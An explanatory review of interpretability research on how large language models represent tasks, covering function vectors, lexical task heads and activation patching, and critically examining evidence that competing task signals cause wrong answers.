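# Competing task representations as a cause of errors in large language models

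## How a language model represents the task it is asked to do

A large language model is a program that continues text. A user supplies the beginning, called the prompt, and the model computes what is likely to come next. One example is the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". Siri is Apple's voice assistant, the Hwasong-6 is a North Korean missile, and the Bluesmobile is the Dodge car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. The intended task is to name the maker of each product, so the right continuation is "Dodge". Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* that the model answered "America".

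They hypothesize that such a prompt activates a second task inside the model, the competing task (here, naming the country a product comes from), which weakens the signal of the intended task, or target task. This weakening is called dilution. The model then carries out the competing task and gives a wrong answer, even though it may well know the right one. Yang and colleagues describe their own analysis of such prompts as exploratory.

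### Instructions and demonstrations

An instruction states the task in words, as in "Given a country, output its capital city. Q: Japan. A:". A prompt with demonstrations instead shows the task through pairs of input and output, as in "Germany: Berlin, Greece: Athens, Japan:". Each complete pair is a demonstration, and the final item, which lacks an output, is the query. A prompt with ten demonstrations is called ten-shot, and one with none is called zero-shot. Picking up a task from demonstrations in the prompt is called in-context learning. The model's weights do not change, and the demonstrations affect only the computation on that prompt.

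Demonstrations rarely specify a task fully. Berlin and Athens are capitals, but each is also the largest city in its country, so a model that inferred the task "name the largest city" would still correctly answer "Tokyo" for Japan. A query like Australia, where the capital is Canberra and the largest city is Sydney, would reveal the difference. "Hwasong-6: North Korea" is similarly ambiguous because it fits at least two tasks, which give different answers for the Bluesmobile.

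### Tokens, layers and attention heads

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One Llama model, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and refines it through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. The activations at one position across all layers form the residual stream, a running state that every layer adds to.

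Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, always from earlier ones and never from later ones. Multilayer perceptrons, also called feedforward networks, work on what the position already holds. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the step from one layer to the next, at the last token of the prompt, as

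$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of the multilayer perceptron and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head number $j$ in that layer. After the last layer, a final step called unembedding turns the state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token comes from those scores.

The answer to "Germany: Berlin, Greece: Athens, Japan:" therefore depends on the state at the final colon. Only attention heads can carry information about Berlin and Athens from their earlier positions to that colon, so researchers looking for task information have concentrated on heads. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters that was used in much of the early work, has 448 heads, 16 in each of its 28 layers.

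The formula adds all components into one vector, so a head that promotes "producer" and a head that promotes "country" can both contribute to the same state. Dilution could therefore mean that the target task's contribution shrinks in absolute size, or that it stays the same size but is small relative to the competing task's contribution. An experiment that measures only absolute size would miss the second case.

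### Recognising a task and carrying it out

Inferring that a prompt asks for capitals is a different job from recalling that the capital of Japan is Tokyo. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, put this in a formula. If $S$ stands for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $T$ for the whole model, they propose that

$$T([S, x]) = f(x; \mathcal{A}(S))$$

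Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the part of the computation that condenses the demonstrations into a description of the task without using the query, and $f$ is the part that applies this description to the query without using the demonstrations directly. It isn't obvious that a transformer would work this way, because its heads can attend to the demonstrations and the query at every layer.

The output of $\mathcal{A}$ is a task representation, which is internal activity that encodes the task the model is to perform, not the answer. Yang and colleagues locate the task and the answer in different attention heads, called lexical task heads and retrieval heads respectively. A model that represents the right task but lacks the fact makes an ordinary factual error. The hypothesis concerns errors that occur when a model could produce the fact but applies the wrong task.

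### Tools that read and tools that intervene

To check any of this, researchers need to examine the model's states between the prompt and the answer. The simplest tool is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding step to an intermediate layer to show which words that layer's state makes most likely. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, used it on GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model. They asked for the capital of Poland after one worked example about France. In the first several layers, neither "Poland" nor "Warsaw" moved up the ranking. Then "Poland" rose to the top and was still there at layer 18, but "Warsaw" replaced it at layer 19. The lens is an approximation. Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks high at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear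 among the top words.

A linear probe can find information that has no obvious word attached to it. It is a simple classifier that the researcher trains on the model's activations, separately from the model. For the capital task, one would collect activations from prompts for many different tasks, label each with its task, and fit

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are the numbers that the probe learns, and $g$ turns the result into a predicted label. If the probe then picks out the capital prompts among activations it was not fitted on, the activations contain the information in a linearly readable form. Failure is harder to interpret, since, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains, the information may be there in a form that only a more complicated probe could recover.

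Neither tool shows that the model uses the information it holds. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, or 37 times chance, on trials where the model had answered wrongly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises the possibility that any probe may detect information left over from earlier processing that no later component uses.

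Activation patching addresses this by changing the computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on a similar prompt, replaces one activation with the stored one, and checks how the output changes. Which components the test finds depends on how the two prompts differ. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre finds the components that process the landmark. Changing "The Colosseum is in the city of" to "The Colosseum is in the country of" finds the components that determine which attribute the model recalls, which is close to a test for the task itself.

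Merullo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with capitals. They took the feedforward output that had turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and substituted it for several late feedforward outputs while the model processed the repeated nonsense text "table mug free China". "Beijing" became the model's top prediction. Across all the countries in their data, the right capital rose from about tenth place to about third and became the top word in 21.3% of cases, while in about 37% the substitution had no real effect. So the vector carries something like "give the capital", but inserting it did not reliably make this model produce the capital.

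Ablation removes a component's contribution, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over a dataset. When Merullo and colleagues ablated feedforward layers, the model became worse at recalling capitals and other facts from memory, but it still performed fairly well when the answer was already in the prompt. Ablation is less precise than patching because it removes everything an activation carries, including information about the language or topic. It can also understate a component's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little in a normal run but take over when another head stops working. In one study, they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

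Patching a good activation into a failing run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Ablating it, or patching a bad activation into a successful run, tests whether it is necessary. If two heads carry the same task signal in parallel, patching one can restore the behaviour even though ablating one doesn't remove it. Probes can also be used in causal tests. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues removed the direction that a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance changed.

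*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) shows that information about a task can be present in a model's activations without affecting what the model does. The study used Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters and prompts in a question-and-answer format, with tasks such as naming capitals. A linear probe could identify the task from tokens throughout the prompt. But when the researchers patched activations into prompts without demonstrations, only those from certain tokens made the model do the task, above all the colon just before an answer. Activations from the letter "Q" and most other formatting tokens did not do so robustly. The main findings also held in Qwen3 models. Li and colleagues call the persistent information inert, and a competing task that is detected only with a probe or the logit lens might be inert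 too.

### Function vectors

Two groups, working independently, first reported in October 2023 that a model's representation of a task can be extracted and reused. Hendel and colleagues gave a model demonstrations followed by a dummy query and recorded the state at the last token in a middle layer. They then ran the model on a new query with no demonstrations and replaced the state at the last token with the recorded one. Across 18 simple tasks and several open models, this kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy achieved with ordinary demonstrations, compared with 10 to 20% without the recorded state. They called the recorded state a task vector, a name other researchers had already given to differences between model weights.

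Todd and colleagues built their version, the function vector, from individual attention heads. For each head they averaged its output at the last token over a set $P_t$ of prompts that all demonstrate the same task $t$:

$$\bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

The point of averaging is that the particular countries vary from prompt to prompt while the task stays constant, so the task should dominate what remains. To find out which heads matter, they shuffled the outputs in the demonstrations so that "Germany" might stand next to "Lima", patched one head's average into the run, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. They repeated this for every head and averaged the gains over tasks and prompts. In GPT-J they kept the ten heads with the largest average gain, a set they call $\mathcal{A}$ (a different use of the letter from Hendel's),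 and summed their mean outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

This sum is the function vector for task $t$. Todd and colleagues added the vector to the model's existing state about a third of the way through the layers, whereas Hendel and colleagues replaced the state. On prompts with no demonstrations, accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These percentages count only queries that the model answers correctly when it has ten demonstrations, so they measure how well the vector elicits an ability the model already has. The vector also worked in ordinary prose. Given the opening "When you think of Netherlands," GPT-J continued with tulips, windmills and cheese. Adding the vector for naming a country's capital made it continue with Amsterdam instead.

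The vector had much less effect when it was added late in the network. Todd and colleagues infer that it triggers computations in the later layers and does not supply the answer, which fits the division between recognising a task and carrying it out. But the method has worked well for only some tasks. On two counting tasks in Li and colleagues' experiments, the extracted vector recovered less than half of the accuracy that the demonstrations gave, even with 32 demonstrations. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, found that vectors worked well for finding the negating word in a sentence but much less well for marking the part of the sentence that it negates. According to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), how a model forms these vectors is still poorly understood.

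Hendel and colleagues also showed a model demonstrations of one task while injecting the vector of another, for example demonstrations of past tenses with the vector for "-ing" forms. The model performed the vector's task in 95% of cases for that pair, and in 77% and 78% for two others. So the state at that one position can override what the text of the prompt demonstrates. But the injected vector overwrote the original state, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when the state contains both tasks at once, as the hypothesis describes.

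### The three claims in the hypothesis

The weakest claim is that the model represents two tasks at once. For the Bluesmobile prompt, its activations would encode both "name the producer" and "name the country". A probe or the logit lens can provide evidence for this. The model could still answer correctly, since it might represent both tasks and carry out the intended one.

To show that the competing task also weakens the target task, researchers must compare the strength of the target signal with and without the competing task active, keeping everything else equal. This is hard to do. For example, replacing "Hwasong-6: North Korea" with "Gmail: Google" removes the hint that the task is about countries, but it also gives the model a cleaner example of a product and its producer. If the target signal then grows, the cleaner example may fully explain the increase.

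The hypothesis is interesting because it claims that the weakening of the target signal causes the wrong answer. A correlation between weak target signals and errors won't establish this, because an unfamiliar query could cause both. Strengthening the target signal until the model answers "Dodge" would be better evidence, but the same boost might correct the answer to a prompt whose signal was weak for an unrelated reason. Removing the competing task's signal while leaving the rest of the computation alone would be stronger evidence. If the answer then changed from "America" to "Dodge", the competing task was responsible for the error. If the answer stayed "America", the hypothesis might be wrong for that prompt, or backup heads might have restored the competing signal.

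## One task asked in different ways

The hypothesis about competing tasks came out of the broader question of why a language model's accuracy depends so much on how a user words a request. In work presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Yang and colleagues compared instructions with demonstrations on 17 simple tasks. These include naming a country's capital or currency, naming the maker of a product, turning a noun into its plural, finding antonyms, and translating single words into French, German or Spanish. The researchers used 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Most of the results below come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

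Each task had five or six versions of its instruction. For antonyms, one was "The antonym of push is", and another asked for the "antithesis" of a given word. The demonstration prompts varied in how many pairs they contained and which ones. All the antonym prompts asked about the same set of words, yet accuracy differed between prompts by up to a factor of four.

Part of a gap like this can come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compares rigid, rule-based scoring with scoring by a second language model that judges whether an answer is acceptable. In one case, accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across prompts under the rules, but varied by only 0.17 under the judge. Antonym tasks are especially prone to this problem because many words have several antonyms. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) examined 41 failed antonym predictions and found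 that 26 were either synonyms of the expected word, such as "bad" for "evil", or prefixes such as "un-" that could begin a valid antonym. Those predictions came from runs with injected function vectors, so the proportion may differ for ordinary prompts. Still, an instruction that leads a model to begin its answer with "The antonym is" could similarly lower its score, even if the model isn't confused about the task.

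### Heads that name the task

To explain the variation, Yang and colleagues looked for internal activity that instructions and demonstrations have in common. They applied the logit lens to the outputs of single attention heads, and noticed that some of these outputs translated into words for the task. One example is head 25 in layer 16, or L16 H25 for short (layers and heads count from zero). These are some of its top words for four prompts:

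| Prompt | Top words from L16 H25 |
|---|---|
| The capital city of Japan is | cities, towns |
| England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan: | cities, towns |
| The company that produces Mini E is | companies, firms |
| The country where Band-e Amir National Park is located is | countries, nations |

From such examples they built a definition. For a single prompt, they took the head's output at the last token, projected it onto the vocabulary and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens. If at least one of the ten was on a preset list of words for the task, the head counted as a lexical task head for that prompt. They then repeated the test over many prompts of the same style. A head that passed on at least 10% of them was a lexical task head for that task and that style. In symbols, the condition is

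$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \mathbb{1}\left[\,D_{10}(a_{\ell j}(p)) \cap L_t \neq \emptyset\,\right] \geq 0.1$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts, $a_{\ell j}(p)$ is the head's output on prompt $p$, $D_{10}$ picks out the ten top tokens, and $L_t$ is the word list for task $t$. The bracket is 1 if a top token is on the list and 0 if none is.

Retrieval heads must pass the same test, with the correct answer in place of the word list. For the question about Japan, a lexical task head would give "cities", while a retrieval head would give "Tokyo".

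The table shows that L16 H25 isn't limited to one task. It seems to represent the kind of thing the answer should be, which doesn't fully describe the task. "Cities" fits both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so this head alone would not help a model choose between Canberra and Sydney. Other heads are more specific. L23 H6, for example, gives "capital" for the instruction about Japan.

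The thresholds are low. With 100 prompts, a head can qualify if only ten of its 1,000 top tokens are on the list, provided they come from ten different prompts. Many of the examples Yang and colleagues print are noisy. For a prompt about plurals, the top words of L18 H8 are "trio", "dozen" and "multiple", along with the fragment "tec". When they varied the number of matching words, the number of top tokens and the percentage of prompts, stricter settings left fewer heads. This check doesn't establish whether the later results on overlap and failure would be the same with a stricter set.

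The word lists are also subjective, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The list for product makers has more than twenty entries, including "institution" and "organisation", while the one for French has four, all spellings of "French" or "français". A longer list gives a head more chances to match, which makes it hard to compare the number of heads between tasks. As a check, they had three other language models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 4.2 Beta) write their own lists. These picked out comparable heads, so the results don't appear to depend on one group's choice of synonyms. The method can still miss any head that represents a task in a form that doesn't translate into words, and all 17 tasks can be described in a word or two.

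### What instructions and demonstrations have in common

For each task, Yang and colleagues collected one set of lexical task heads from instructions and another from demonstrations, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. On average, 73% of a task's heads were common to both styles. Similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, also shared many heads, while unrelated ones such as translation often used different heads. Some of the overlap between tasks comes from the method. The lists for "name the country of this park" and "name the country of this landmark" both consist of words for country and nation, so a head that qualifies for one is likely to qualify for the other.

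The overlap between styles helps rule out the explanation that these heads merely copy words from the prompt. The instruction "The capital city of Japan is" contains the word "city", so a head that only copied would pass the test. Some of the printed examples do show signs of copying: after "The antonym of push is", the top tokens of two heads are variants of "ant". But "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" contains no word for city, so a head that gives "cities" there must have derived it from the pairs. The park prompts are an exception, since their queries contain "National" and "nation" is on the list.

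Lexical task heads also exist in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Yang and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of one Llama, one Gemma and one Qwen model. For most tasks, the base version had fewer of these heads, but they were largely in the same places and had similar effects. Instruction tuning therefore seems to add to the heads that the base model already has.

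Yang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether a head sends the same signal in both styles and whether that signal matters, since overlap in location doesn't show either. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task, as Todd and colleagues had done for function vectors.

They then ran the model on a prompt with no task information at all, just "Japan:", and replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with these averages, multiplied by a scaling factor $s$:

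$$y' = f\left(\tilde{p} \mid A_c := s\,\bar{A}_c^{\,t}\right)$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde{p}$ is the bare prompt, $\bar{A}_c^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $c$ for task $t$, and $y'$ is the new answer. A factor of 1 gives a head its average strength, and a factor of 3 would triple it. Each average went back into the head it came from. Pham and colleagues, who tested this placement for function vectors in three models, found that it worked better than adding up the averages and inserting the sum at one layer. The gain in accuracy was as large as 0.156.

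If instructions and demonstrations produce the same signal, averages from either should work about equally well. Yang and colleagues patched the same heads in the same bare prompts, with averages from either demonstrations or one of several instructions, and accuracy rose by similar amounts in each case. Depending on the task, the patched heads recovered between about 10% and 90% of the model's performance. At the lower end, most of the mechanism must lie elsewhere, and Yang and colleagues describe lexical task heads as only part of it. The heads that produce function vectors, for example, are largely separate from them.

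A control experiment patched average activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, into the heads for capitals. The two tasks share some heads, but the currency activations didn't have the same effect. So the improvement depends on what the heads carry, not just on which heads are active. The control can't show how precise that content is, because currencies and capitals are very different kinds of answer, and a signal that meant only "give a city" would produce the same result. Patching in activations from "name the largest city" would be a harder test.

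### Weak activation in failed prompts

Yang and colleagues then turned from prompts that work to prompts that fail, hypothesizing that in these the right heads are active but too weak. One example is again the Bluesmobile, for which the model sometimes answers with the film's title, "The Blues Brothers". They attribute this to free association, in which the model produces a word that goes with the query because the task signal is too weak to steer it towards the maker.

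They compared correct and incorrect prompts in two ways, by the number of lexical task heads that were active and by the size of those heads' outputs. They measured size with the $L_2$ norm, which is the length of a vector:

$$\lVert a \rVert_2 = \sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2 + \dots + a_d^2}$$

Prompts that led to correct answers tended to have more active heads and larger head outputs. The norm is a crude measure of these outputs because it captures a vector's length but not its direction. L16 H25, for example, could produce equally long vectors for "companies" and "countries". If a failing prompt made the head switch from one to the other, the norm might not change, even though the head would no longer signal the intended task. The number of active heads is more informative because it depends on words that match the intended task.

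A second way to vary the signal is to change the number of demonstrations. Models generally become more accurate with more demonstrations, and Yang and colleagues found that the number of lexical task heads and the size of their outputs also rose. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy correlated positively with the number of heads or the size of their outputs. Each data point represented a different number of demonstrations, so anything else that increases with more demonstrations, such as the clarity of the answer format, would show a similar correlation.

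Yang and colleagues suggest that these heads may be one place where a model accumulates evidence about the task. They take this idea from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, who studied how examples push a model towards a persona, such as that of a narcissist. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fitted the persona. In some runs they also added a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's activations that favours the persona. They then fitted this equation:

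$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ is the strength of the steering vector. The model's initial inclination is $b$, and $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the data. The left side is called the log-odds. It is zero when $p$ is 50%, negative below that and positive above. The equation predicted the model's behaviour on held-out data very well, with an average correlation of 0.98.

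In this equation, the effects of examples and steering add up. Each further example adds less than the one before, but the probability can still change suddenly, because a small change in log-odds shifts the probability most when it is near 50%. If lexical task heads work like this, a prompt whose signal is a little too weak could fail almost every time, while a slightly different wording succeeds.

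To test whether weak activation causes errors, Yang and colleagues took prompts that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with averages from correct prompts. When they scaled these averages up, the model answered some of the failed prompts correctly. Accuracy could only rise from zero, because they had selected only failures, and any large disturbance might have corrected some answers. The currency control makes disturbance less likely as a general explanation, since the wrong content had little effect there, although those prompts were bare queries.

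As Yang and colleagues increased the scaling factor in the same intervention, more retrieval heads had the correct answer among their top ten tokens, and individual retrieval heads contributed more to that answer's score. Earlier research on factual recall had found heads that retrieve many things connected with a subject, such as "Tokyo", "Japanese" and "kimonos" for Japan. Yang and colleagues interpret the task signal as a filter that would narrow these down to the city.

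This account can apply only to lexical task heads that come before the retrieval heads they influence. Some of the printed examples are in the model's last layer, where no later head can receive their output. One of these, L31 H7, gives "French" for prompts that ask for a French translation. It can only affect the answer directly, perhaps by making French words more likely in general. The experiment scales all the heads together, so it doesn't separate this direct effect from the effect through retrieval heads.

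### Why a repair does not reveal a competing task

The repairs are good evidence that strengthening the target signal can correct a wrong answer, but much weaker evidence about why the signal was too weak.

Suppose a prompt gives the intended task log-odds of −1, or a probability of about 27%. An intervention that adds 2 raises the log-odds to +1 and the probability to about 73%. The arithmetic is the same whether the task is unfamiliar, there were too few demonstrations, or one demonstration pointed to another task. Bigelow and colleagues also compare the persona with all the alternatives combined, so low log-odds could reflect one strong rival or many weak ones, such as the free associations that lead to "The Blues Brothers". The equation is only an analogy here, because Yang and colleagues replace the outputs of attention heads, whereas Bigelow and colleagues add a vector.

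A successful repair is also hard to interpret, because when Yang and colleagues patch a head, they put in the target signal and delete whatever the head was carrying before. L16 H25 gives "companies" for products and "countries" for parks. If a misleading demonstration made it give "countries" for the Bluesmobile, patching in the average for product makers would remove "countries" and restore "companies" at once. Either change could explain the repair. One could separate them by adding "companies" while leaving "countries" in place, or by removing "countries" and adding nothing.

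A scaling factor of 1 gives the heads in a failed prompt the strength typical of successful prompts. If weak activation were the only problem, this should often be enough to make the prompt succeed. A prompt that needs a much larger factor probably has another problem, which the extra strength compensates for.

Large factors can also push a model into states that it never reaches by itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common ways of intervening on activations, and all three produced activations outside the model's natural range. They mention published experiments that multiplied values by up to 15. Unnatural activations can be harmless, for example when the difference doesn't affect later layers. But in small artificial networks, Grant and colleagues constructed cases where such activations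 switched on a normally inactive pathway and the network still gave the output that the researchers' hypothesis predicted. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a related finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow as the patched activations move further from the originals. These findings don't show that the repairs by Yang and colleagues work through an abnormal pathway, but they do mean that a repair at a factor of 1 or 2 would be better evidence about ordinary failures than one at a factor of 10.

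A successful patch also does not prove that the model relies on these particular heads. Pham and colleagues selected heads for function vectors with two different methods. The methods picked mostly different heads, but both sets made the models carry out instructions with similar accuracy when the researchers chose heads separately for each task. Yang and colleagues use a third method, selecting heads by the words they translate into. A model may well have several sets of heads that can trigger the same task, and strengthening one set might make up for a fault in another.

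The analyses support weak activation as a cause of some errors, but they don't show what weakens it. Showing that a competing task was present requires looking for that task's own heads in the failing prompts. Yang and colleagues did this in separate experiments with ambiguous demonstrations.

### Two-step questions and code

Yang and colleagues also tried the method on three kinds of question that combine two tasks. One asks for the capital of the country where a park is located, so the model must go from Hirkan National Park to Azerbaijan and then to Baku. Another starts from a landmark, and the third asks for the head of the company that makes a product. They identified lexical task heads for each step separately, such as "country" heads and "capital city" heads, and then patched both sets. This recovered between 12% and 50% of performance across the three kinds of question.

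The model needs two task representations to answer these questions. Signs of both "country" and "capital" in its activations would not indicate a conflict, because identifying the country is a step toward finding the capital. Similarly, "company" and "country" might both be active for the Bluesmobile because the model is working out that Dodge is an American company. A second task therefore counts as a competitor only if it interferes with the first.

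The experiments with code come closer to showing such interference. Yang and colleagues used 164 programming problems from HumanEval-X, a set of coding tests, and looked for attention heads whose outputs decode to "Python" or "JavaScript". One head, L9 H13, does both, depending on the prompt. When they gave the model JavaScript problems and amplified the "Python" heads by a moderate factor, it produced Python in 90% of cases.

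The printed example is a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. At a factor of 1, the model completed it in ordinary JavaScript. At 6, it wrote a Python loop but began every line with the two slashes that mark a comment in JavaScript. At 10, the output broke down into repetitions of "Python". In the reverse experiment, with a Python problem and amplified "JavaScript" heads, the model likewise wrote code in the amplified language but put it behind Python's comment sign.

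Here the researchers supplied the competing signal themselves, and the model stopped doing the task the prompt set. This is direct evidence that a strong enough signal for the wrong task can override the right one. But at a factor of 1, the model continued in JavaScript, so an ordinary prompt would have to activate a competing task much more strongly than that, or the intended task much more weakly, to cause the same kind of error.

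## Ambiguous examples that fit a second task

The hypothesis concerns prompts whose text alone activates a competing task. Yang and colleagues noticed possible cases among the model's mistakes on the product task, where some prompts contained a demonstration that could be read in two ways. They then ran one comparison with products and another with short lists of numbers.

### Makers and countries

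In the first comparison, every ambiguous prompt contained the same misleading demonstration, for example "Hwasong-6: North Korea", and the queries were different products. The control prompts had the same queries and number of demonstrations, but used pairs such as "Gmail: Google", which are unambiguous "at least to an average human".

Matching the queries rules out the possibility that a weak signal on the ambiguous prompts only means the product is unfamiliar, as it might if those prompts asked about obscure vehicles and the control prompts about iPhones. The number of demonstrations must also match because lexical task heads become more active as a prompt gains demonstrations.

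Yang and colleagues counted the lexical task heads that each group of prompts activated and measured the strength of the heads' outputs, both for the target task (naming the producer) and for the competing task (naming the country). The ambiguous prompts tended to activate fewer heads for the target task than the control prompts did, and to activate them less strongly. They activated the heads for the competing task more strongly.

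The paper's text gives the direction of these differences, but their sizes appear only in charts. The text also doesn't state how often either group of prompts led to a wrong answer, so "America" for the Bluesmobile remains a single example. A more informative analysis would compare individual prompts to see whether the model names a country most often when the country heads are most active.

### A weaker target and a stronger competitor

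Yang and colleagues found changes in both signals, as one would expect if the second task had weakened the first. A change in only one signal might also lead the model to name a country. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the producer signal has a strength of 10 in a control prompt and the country signal a strength of 2. If an ambiguous demonstration raised the country signal to 9 and left the producer signal at 10, the producer task would be weaker only relative to the country task. If the producer signal instead fell to 1 and the country signal stayed at 2, the country task would be no more active than in a prompt that works.

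The producer signal might also be weaker simply because the ambiguous prompt has one fewer clear demonstration. Deleting the ambiguous demonstration, which leaves "Siri: Apple; Bluesmobile:", could help test this. If the producer signal is just as weak with the shorter prompt, adding "Hwasong-6: North Korea" had no effect on it. If the signal is stronger, adding the missile weakened it, which is much closer to what dilution means. Yang and colleagues don't describe such a comparison.

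Some heads, such as L16 H25, also serve both tasks. If words for "country" push words for "company" out of such a head's top ten tokens, that single change takes a head away from the target task and adds one to the competing task. This is still a kind of competition, but it differs from a case where one signal overpowers a separate one.

The measurements of strength are more helpful on this point. Yang and colleagues may have measured strength by the length of a head's output, as they did when they compared correct and incorrect prompts. If so, a shared head contributes the same value to both tasks, and when strength falls for one task and rises for the other, the change must come mainly from heads that belong to only one of them.

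The name "North Korea" might also have an effect of its own, because a head that reacts to country names anywhere in the text could produce "country" even if the model had no tendency to name the Bluesmobile's country. Prompts with country names in the products but companies as the answers would show how large this effect is.

These comparisons don't change anything inside the model, and Yang and colleagues claim only "initial evidence" for a competing task. To test whether the country heads cause the model to answer "America", one could replace their outputs on the ambiguous prompts with their average outputs on the control prompts and see whether the answer becomes "Dodge".

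One could also check whether the producer signal recovers, but this works only for country heads in an earlier layer than the producer head. Attention heads in the same layer work in parallel, and those in later layers run afterward, so neither can change the producer head's output. A country head in one of these layers could still outweigh the producer signal in the sum that determines the answer.

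### The even number or the first number

The second experiment tests whether the pattern extends beyond factual knowledge. The model sees short lists of numbers, each followed by one number from the list, and must work out the rule of selection. These are the printed prompts:

| Group | Demonstrations | Printed query | Rules that fit the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | [2,5] → 2, [3,4] → 4 | [1,6] | the even number |
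| Ambiguous | [2,5] → 2, [4,3] → 4 | [6,1] | the even number, the first number |

The target task is to select the even number. In some ways this experiment is cleaner than the one with products, because the demonstrations in the two groups contain the same digits and the same answers and differ only in the order of 3 and 4. An unfamiliar missile or the name of a country therefore cannot explain the result.

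Accuracy was 94% with the control prompts and 0% with the ambiguous ones. A model that picked one of the two numbers at random would score about 50%, so the 0% score suggests that the model consistently followed some other rule, most likely "take the first number".

However, the ambiguous query printed in the paper, [6,1], can't show this, because 6 is both the even number and the first number, so a model that followed either rule would be scored as correct. A model that always took the first number would get the 0% score only if every query had its even number second, as in [1,6].

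This creates a problem for the control group, which used the same queries. If the even number is always second, so is the right answer. The last demonstration in the printed control prompt, [3,4] → 4, also selects the second number. A model that just repeated the position from the last demonstration, without identifying even numbers, would score 100% on the control prompts and 0% on the ambiguous ones, close to the reported results.

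Such behaviour is plausible, because earlier research had found that language models favour answers that appear late in the prompt. To guard against this and similar biases, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, put their examples in random order and adjusted the model's scores. For the number lists, swapping the two control demonstrations would help, so that the answer in the last one is the first number. Another check would be to use some queries like [6,1] in the control prompts. A model that selects even numbers would answer 6, and one that repeats the position of the last answer would answer 1.

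Whether the control prompts are unambiguous also depends on which rules one considers. Their demonstrations fit "take the power of two" as well as "take the even number", because 2 and 4 are powers of two and 3 and 5 are not. For the query [1,6], the power-of-two rule gives 1, which is also a power of two. The 94% result shows that the model rarely, if ever, used this rule, presumably because it is much less obvious.

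### Heads for "pair" and "two"

For the number lists, Yang and colleagues compared how many lexical task heads the two groups of prompts activated, and they report the same pattern as for products. Ambiguous prompts activated fewer heads for the target task and more for the competing one. To identify the heads, the researchers used prompts that fit only one of the rules. Some of the words that these heads produced are:

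| Head | Rule in the prompt | Top words include |
|---|---|---|
| L13 H21 | even | pair, two, duo |
| L18 H8 | even | pairs, duo, couple |
| L21 H29 | even | similar, remaining, companion |
| L17 H26 | first | first, starting, beginning |
| L20 H29 | first | first |
| L28 H11 | first | initial, one, once |

The words for the competing task fit well. Those for the target task are doubtful, because "even" is not among them. "Duo", "couple" and "companion" describe a list of two items, which fits every list in this experiment, and have nothing to do with divisibility. "Two" and "pair" could be defended, since even numbers are divisible by two and "pair" is the French word for "even".

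The behaviour of the same heads on other tasks also suggests this. L18 H8 gives "trio", "dozen" and "multiple" for prompts about plurals, so it seems to represent how many things there are. L13 H21 and L21 H29 give "opposite" for prompts about antonyms, where two words also belong together. The appendix includes the word lists for the 17 main tasks but not for this one, so readers can't see which words counted as a match for "even".

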